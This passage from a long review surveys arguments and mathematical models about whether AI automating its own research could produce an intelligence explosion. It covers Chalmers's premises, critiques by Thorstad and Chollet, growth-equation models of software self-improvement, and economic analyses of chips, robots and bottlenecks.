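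For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that intelligent life might be an extraordinary fluke, and that only planets where it arose would have anyone to make the evolutionary argument. In a 2012 follow-up, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers conceded that this was a serious worry and relied mainly on emulation.

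The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction does not, and neither does brain emulation, since making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original.

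The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

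The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every step to be at least a certain size. This requirement makes the argument valid but leaves open whether real systems could keep taking steps of that size.

Chalmers gives only one example of a small difference in ability having a large effect on what gets designed, which is thin evidence for a claim about what always happens. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he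 was without designing anything comparable.

Chalmers can avoid the confusion by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, provided that increasing it also increases other abilities people care about. He can also restrict the thesis to the generations needed to reach AI++. Diminishing returns could still set in before then, and Chalmers calls them perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks it more likely that people or AI systems would choose not to continue. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff doubted that the US government would block such research, because it would fear that another country would get there first.

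### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may reach human level. He doubts that it could then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. Fast growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and reached infinity in 2026.

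He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing research would also face increasingly hard problems, because the difficulty doesn't depend on who works on them. That is right, but as with computer chips, a workforce that grows faster than the difficulty can still speed up discoveries for a while.

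The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot go any faster, the whole runs only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI piece that intelligent agents often find ways around scarce inputs, which is why the world economy has kept growing and never ran out of wheat. But this can take years when it means building a factory or a power station. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months. Physical limits rule out endless growth, but human brains are probably far from reaching them.

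Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, citing chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The ratings are a poor example, because a fixed gap in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Weather prediction is a better example for Thorstad, because the range of accurate forecasts is measured in days, which are a linear scale.

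*Rebooting the singularity* responds by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. This distinction seems right, because Thorstad's objections count heavily against growth through many orders of magnitude but much less against a burst that ends after several years' worth of progress.

### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

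The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. In Chollet's view, most of what people can do comes from their tools and culture, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

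He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a tiny, orderly fraction of those problems. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next toss lands heads, so after four heads in a row the probability is 5/6. The rule has no advantage over guessing on a fair coin, but its predictions come to reflect the bias of any unfair one. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule can't detect. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world that has patterns, and the theorem sets no useful limit on AI.

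Yudkowsky tests the rest of Chollet's essay by asking whether the same reasoning would prove that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and even the smartest of them have never built a rocket. He uses this test to reject Chollet's claim that superhuman AI would do no better than a clever person because people with very high IQs have not taken over the world. Human brains differ only slightly from one another, he argues, so comparing them reveals little about what a very different mind could do.

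This argument is weaker against the claim that outside constraints limit the speed of progress. Chollet pointed out that science has advanced at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists and the quality of their tools have risen sharply. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames bureaucracy, without offering evidence. He argues more convincingly that needing some experience of the world does not mean needing decades of it. Experiments would be needed to find out how much slow, real-world experience an AI researcher requires.

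Chollet has since put his view differently, comparing increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Even if he is right about how efficiently a mind can learn, machines could still think faster, remember more or work in larger numbers. The comparison also doesn't show how close human intelligence already is to the limit.

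### How language models have changed the arguments

Language models have developed much as the first step of Christiano's argument suggests. Each leading model had a slightly weaker predecessor, and rival companies soon had comparable models. Anthropic describes a similar progression in its own work. Its staff wrote code themselves in 2021, began copying short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. A seed AI from one small team now looks far less likely than it did in 2008, because training a leading model takes so much computing power.

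His second step has held up less well. AI systems can do original research in mathematics, but the world economy is still growing at about its usual rate. This makes Yudkowsky's expectation that AI abilities would develop well before their economic effects look more plausible.

The overhang argument now takes a new form. Companies already use their largest clusters for training, so there is no large stock of idle chips that a new program could suddenly use. But training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the same chips can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. This happens with every new model, which weakens the objection that an overhang happens only once.

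Chollet's description of AI as confined to narrow tasks is out of date, since a single model can now write programs, translate and prove theorems. He was more accurate about culture, since language models get much of their ability from text that people wrote. But they absorb that text in months, and a company can then copy the result, while every child has to learn from the beginning. The environment could still hold AI back, because text cannot supply the results of experiments that nobody has run.

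The second of Chalmers's premises has gained the most support, because companies have repeatedly extended the same broad method with more computing power, more data and better training. The proportionality thesis has gained less. Companies also spent far more on the method each year, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more capable AI researchers.

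## Mathematical models of AI improving its own software

Good and Chalmers argued that AI that was better at research would build better AI, but neither could calculate how much harder each improvement would be than the last. Economists studying how research raises productivity have developed an equation for this. Several researchers have applied it to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

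### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality and dA/dt is how fast it improves. One way to measure A is by efficiency, where doubling A means the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable system. E is research labour, the effective number of human and AI researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 1, each doubling of A halves A's percentage growth rate.

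While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If better software makes AI systems cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more of them, so E = kA for some constant k. If better software makes the systems more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in the same proportion, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Substituting kA for E gives

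dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β)

This rate rises as A grows if the ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort, is above 1. If r is 1, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, software quality still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### How quickly progress would speed up

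Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling they assume 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace for the efficiency of training. Progress becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Rounding up to nine gives a total of

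4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI systems make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

Modest changes to the exponents produce a very different future. The table keeps β at 1.01 and changes only λ.

| | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
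| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40 months | 75 months |

In the last column, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. As with Bostrom's recalcitrance, the cases look similar at first, and the second doublings differ by less than two months.

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because economists usually read λ as a measure of duplicated effort, which cannot be above 1. Taken literally, 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help each other more than they get in each other's way. In an online comment, Davidson preferred a λ of about 0.4 and added that there is little evidence to determine its value.

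This matters even if the estimate of r is right. When software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, r is simply the first rate divided by the second, so historical data can reveal the ratio of λ to β without revealing either exponent. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. Keeping r at Chan and colleagues' value and lowering λ stretches the timetable considerably:

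| λ | β | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time | Total improvement in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 9 | 17 months | About 500-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months | About 4,000-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 30 | 55 months | About a billionfold |

With Davidson's value for λ, software would have to become a billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, and it might well reach the limit of possible improvement first.

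### The jump at full automation

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but not how fast it is at that moment. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from today's pace. Yet they also estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, while frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the company's daily capacity of about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) by 500,000. That is roughly how many tokens AI systems used, in one set of tests, on work that would take a person up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models.

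Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 1,000^0.4, or about 16, so a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes about nine days. Since r is only 0.8, each later doubling takes 7% longer than the last. A still grows a thousandfold in about four months, compared with almost four years at the old pace.

This example suggests that an intelligence explosion could happen without self-sustaining acceleration, which Chan and colleagues treat as necessary. In it, years of progress happen in months even though the feedback loop is fading. In practice, companies would probably automate research in stages, which would spread the jump over a longer period. A shortage of chips for experiments could also make the jump much smaller.

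The equation may fail when research labour grows this fast. Ho and Whitfill point out that it was designed for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. It also places no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

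### Faster than exponential, but finite

The doublings in Chan and colleagues' example get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. The growth equation always produces such a mathematical singularity when r is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

His simplest example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising. Integrating 1/(A log A) gives the time A takes to reach a given size. The integral is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

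An AI workforce might grow like this if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form of growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it needs a delicate balance, because duplicated work or a growing shortage of ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential rate or slower.

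He has a stronger reason to doubt that growth would become infinite. A feedback loop takes time to go round, and Ord calls the time for one turn the generation time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability that it brings, his theorem states that a mathematical singularity occurs exactly when

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite period, and their total gains must grow without limit.

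| Generation times | Gain in each generation | Mathematical singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | Capability squares | No |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months, … | Capability doubles | No, because the times add up without limit |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months, … | One unit | Yes, after 12 months |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months, … | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ units, … | No, because the total gain never exceeds 2 |

A mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic a take-off would be. A system that starts with a capability of 10 and squares it every six months reaches 10 million billion after two years, yet has no singularity. A system that gains one unit in the first six months, and each further unit in half the time of the last, reaches a singularity at twelve months, but an hour before then it has gained only about 13 units.

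An infinite result can also come from the choice of measure. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%.

### How generation time limits the speed

A short doubling time doesn't require a short generation time, since a single generation could bring several doublings. But the delay between generations can still slow an explosion considerably. Suppose the AI workforce in the 17-month example improves only every three months, when a new model is ready, while ideas keep getting harder to find in between. Progress would then be about twice as fast as at the start after 18 months, and ten times as fast after about three years.

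Chan and colleagues consider three months a realistic length for a training run today. Companies can shorten the self-improvement loop by improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody knows how far this can go. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign the tools around it in seconds, but thinks such improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

He finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually capability levels off near a ceiling. The fast exponential phase could be dangerous even without a singularity.

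Burtsev's independent model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the delay more directly, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. A small gain in capability makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier improvements. If the first effect is larger, the reproduction number is above 1 and the gain grows with each cycle of self-improvement. If capability is measured as the logarithm of A in the growth equation, this number equals r.

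In Burtsev's model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number, which limits how much a small extra gain can multiply in each turn of the loop. If the number is 1.5 and a turn takes six months, the gain grows by at most 50% every six months.

Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of self-amplifying feedback, since it may reflect heavy spending, and slow progress is weak evidence against it, since a loop that has just passed the threshold amplifies gains very slowly. Ord similarly concludes from his theorem that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on everything that happens later.

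Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none could cross it alone. Suppose a one-unit gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 units at that company and 0.4 units at its rival. Each company has a reproduction number of 0.7 in isolation, but if both gain one unit, each gains 1.1 units on the next turn. A measurement inside a single company could miss this combined effect.

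### Multiplying around the loops

In the growth equation, AI feeds back into research through one path. Cunningham and colleagues split that path into steps and allow for other paths. They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in software efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

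They multiply the elasticities around each loop, then add the loops together. In their basic model, software efficiency affects new discoveries in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable of looking for it. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. In the growth equation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI researchers is λ, so the condition is

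(1 − β) + λ > 1

This is the same condition as λ > β. Chan and colleagues' figures give −0.01 + 1.40 = 1.39. The more general method lets researchers measure each step separately and allows for the possibility that the steps weaken as AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives returns to research of 1. For progress to accelerate by itself, each doubling of efficiency must then at least double research effort, or add about 15% more effort for every point on the index.

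The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. AI gave the company's engineers roughly no benefit at the start of that period, and by the end they reported that it made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), or about 1.5 times as much research effort for each doubling of efficiency.

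The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions and people are only part of what research requires. A lower figure would strengthen the finding that feedback was not yet self-sustaining. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest improvements may have contributed more. The threshold is also uncertain, and would fall from 15% to 11% if returns to research were 1.4 instead of 1. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists involved, call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

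### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to produce economic value elsewhere. Self-improvement only requires narrow capability to feed back into research, so it could accelerate with little effect on economic output. AI systems might become extremely good at making programs run faster, because a computer can check the result within minutes, while getting better only slowly at running a business or a hospital. Progress could still spread if, for instance, a narrow system found a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples.

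The loop can also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves, and progress then stops unless AI can improve the other one too. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows. A spurt could satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted.

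### Why more researchers may not replace better ones

In the growth equation, E is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably not change the world much.

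When a project needs one decisive idea, adding researchers helps only if they have some chance of finding it. A million researchers who could never find it would do no better than a thousand. But if each of a thousand mediocre researchers has a one-in-a-thousand chance and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, though somebody still has to recognise the right idea among a thousand suggestions.

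Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^−μ. A software-driven explosion requires both

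λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, with 0 meaning not at all. The left condition concerns efficiency and becomes r > 1 when η is 1. The right condition concerns capability.

Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks left to people become a bottleneck. If AI does 90% of tasks at no cost, research speeds up at most tenfold when σ is 0 and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61.

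Greater capability alone is not enough either, because it does not increase the total supply of research labour. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Teaching the AI to do more tasks lets the laboratory use its chips more flexibly, but the laboratory cannot have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour unless the AI also becomes more efficient.

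In the model, people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if their share shrinks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters more than when the last human task is automated.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition is only narrowly met. The estimates are uncertain enough that both conditions hold in only 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of all simulations. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion.

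The capability estimate rests on a stronger assumption than the efficiency one. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it, and calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the remaining work. But a short task can be hard. Choosing which experiment to run might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond a system that can complete days-long software tasks. If so, capability could be closer to its threshold than estimated.

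The model also still lets quantity make up for quality within each task, which is part of the problem it was meant to solve. Smarter systems could make an explosion more likely than such models imply. Davidson guesses that, with the gain in intelligence included, doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling research labour twice. In the growth equation, E would then be proportional to A², and progress would accelerate if 2λ were greater than β, so an r of just over 0.5 would be enough.

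## Models that add chips, robots and the wider economy

A software-driven intelligence explosion is limited to existing chips. If AI also designed better chips, built more of them and raised the economic output that funds them, growth could continue after software could improve no further. But these steps depend on factories, power stations and the rest of the economy, which change more slowly than software.

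### Three loops with different speeds

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, then build and run the factories.

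| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to print a stock of new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so the gains from the three loops multiply, to a combined factor of 10²³. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 90% for all three loops together. Their percentages are rough judgements that assume AI does all the work in the loop and that regulation and conflict don't interfere.

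Software has the most room to improve, but weak returns to research could stop progress before it reaches that limit. Returns to chip research look much stronger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys, compared with 1.2 doublings of output for software. AI would probably get fewer than five doublings from chip research, because past inputs also included equipment and experiments.

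In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as there are enough raw materials. Any improvement in the robots then accelerates this feedback loop.

Davidson and colleagues expect software to come first, since it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on their own researchers' work. Chip research relies on physical experiments and on know-how that specialists pass on in person, and production needs advanced robots. They describe three plausible outcomes:

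- **Gradual:** software and chip research are not enough by themselves, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates as robots build factories.
- **Bumpy:** software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the other loops bring a second acceleration later.
- **Rapid:** software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before the first acceleration fades.

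In the bumpy case, observers could easily mistake the slowdown for the end of the process. Even in the rapid case, Davidson and colleagues think a take-off lasting minutes or days is very unlikely, because of how long it takes to train a model.

### Factories that build their own workers

Economies grow slowly today partly because they can build machines but not workers. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings. In a standard growth model, doubling the machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Doubling the workers as well doubles output. If robots can do the workers' jobs, investment can double the labour along with the machines and buildings. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the research group Epoch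 AI added general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 to such a model and got growth of 30% a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast physical output could grow, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It replaces human labour with robots and chips, which industries buy like any other input, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. At that rate, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half the output goes to other uses instead of further growth, doubling takes 20 months. This growth requires no new technology other than AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost.

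The first few years would be slower, because hardly any of the robots exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rose to tens of millions within a few years. Production is now growing much more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that production of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, compared with roughly 17,000 today. Reaching 20 million humanoids a year would take ten doublings, or 30 years at the rate for robots of all kinds.

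Binder's timetable therefore depends on profits large enough to transform the supply chain. Profits might be that large, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder counts physical quantities such as steel and electricity because goods would become so cheap that their prices would be a poor guide to how much is produced. An industrial explosion might therefore look much smaller when measured by world output, as in Christiano's definition of take-off.

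### When research fields feed one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine research and the wider economy in one model. Its research fields form a network in which progress in one field can speed up research in another. Better chips speed up software research, for instance, and better software lets the same chips do more research on chips. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive, heading for infinity in finite time, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

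*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a companion article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that explosive growth would follow if AI did just 13% of the tasks in every sector.

A simplified calculation with round numbers shows how the figure can be so small. Suppose the effective workforce, counting people and AI, grows by 1% in every sector. Once research and investment have caught up, chips are 5% better for the same money and software is 1% better. The economy also produces about 1.5% more, partly through better technology elsewhere, and this pays for 1.5% more chips. Together these gains provide about 7.5% more AI labour. If AI does a share f of all tasks, the effective workforce grows by a further 7.5f per cent. Growth feeds itself if that is more than the original 1%:

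f × (5 + 1 + 1.5) > 1, so f > 1/7.5 ≈ 13%

At 8% automation, a 1% gain leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Growth roughly doubles but does not explode, and in the full model 8% automation also doubles long-run growth. Chip research matters most because its returns are so high. In the full model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

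Just above the threshold, output could take many decades to explode. But if AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, the model would reach a mathematical singularity within six years.

The simple version of the model assumes that a 1 per cent increase in AI labour always raises the effective workforce by f per cent, whether there are a million AI workers or a trillion, and however scarce human labour becomes. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, but finds that explosive growth can still occur despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

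### The slowest essential task

Thorstad's objection from bottlenecks applies to production as well as research. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous, output rises at most tenfold. A tenfold rise requires the people who did the automated work to move to the remaining tenth. If only the specialists who already did that part can do it, output does not rise.

Economists call such limiting tasks weak links. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may hold it back before then. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable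 Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the effect. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had still done only the tasks they did in 1950. Machines contributed mostly by taking on more tasks, because slower tasks, the weak links, soon limit the gains from doing the same tasks ever faster.

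Their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation continues. If it follows the pattern of US business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. These numbers are preliminary. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

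Weak links are a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from partial automation, but the limit they set rises as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over half of the remaining tenth, the limit on output rises from tenfold to twentyfold. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and that AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then. The second claim is less certain than the first, because the last tasks may be the hardest.

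A ceiling on output also does not determine how quickly output approaches it. A tenfold rise over ten years means growth of 26% a year, while the same rise over fifty years means less than 5%.

### Adoption and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason to expect slow change. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Quick progress in methods does little to speed up adoption, because organisations have to rearrange their work and, in risky fields, first establish that a system is safe. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

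Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. Generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. 80,000 Hours adds that digital workers could fill existing jobs, so employers would not have to redesign the workplace first. This is a good reply if AI becomes as dependable as a competent employee. But an AI that makes occasional serious mistakes still needs supervision and new procedures, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to cause the delays.

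Binder also expects competition to defeat regulation, since a state that banned the robots would lose factories to its neighbours. This argument is more convincing for factories than for hospitals and courts, which cannot move to places with looser rules.

The case for slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for customers or other industries before using a new model in their own research.

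### Rapid AI progress in a slow economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual economic growth over the next few years, while Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions (Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*). Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that a forecast of about Acemoglu's size amounts to assuming that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level, whereas Epoch AI's high figures depend on the assumption that AI can replace most human labour.

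Epoch AI's GATE model simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. 80,000 Hours uses the model as an example of a slower take-off, in which AI, technology and industry accelerate together over 5 to 20 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

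AI research can accelerate before chip production, robotics or the wider economy does. Chan and colleagues' example of a software-driven explosion lasts 17 months, less time than it usually takes to build a chip factory. By the end, one company's AI systems might be improving ten times as fast as before while the world economy still grew by about 3% a year. The company would be using most of its chips for research, and other firms would barely have begun to use the results.

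This gap could not widen forever if AI research kept needing more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power. They add that shortages of electricity and capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit how much computing power can grow. A company might make several years' worth of progress on its existing chips and then have to wait for new power stations to be built.

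AI could be dangerous even while the economy changes slowly. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because production needs every link to work, but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it could do most of the work in either.

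## What past growth and past inventions suggest

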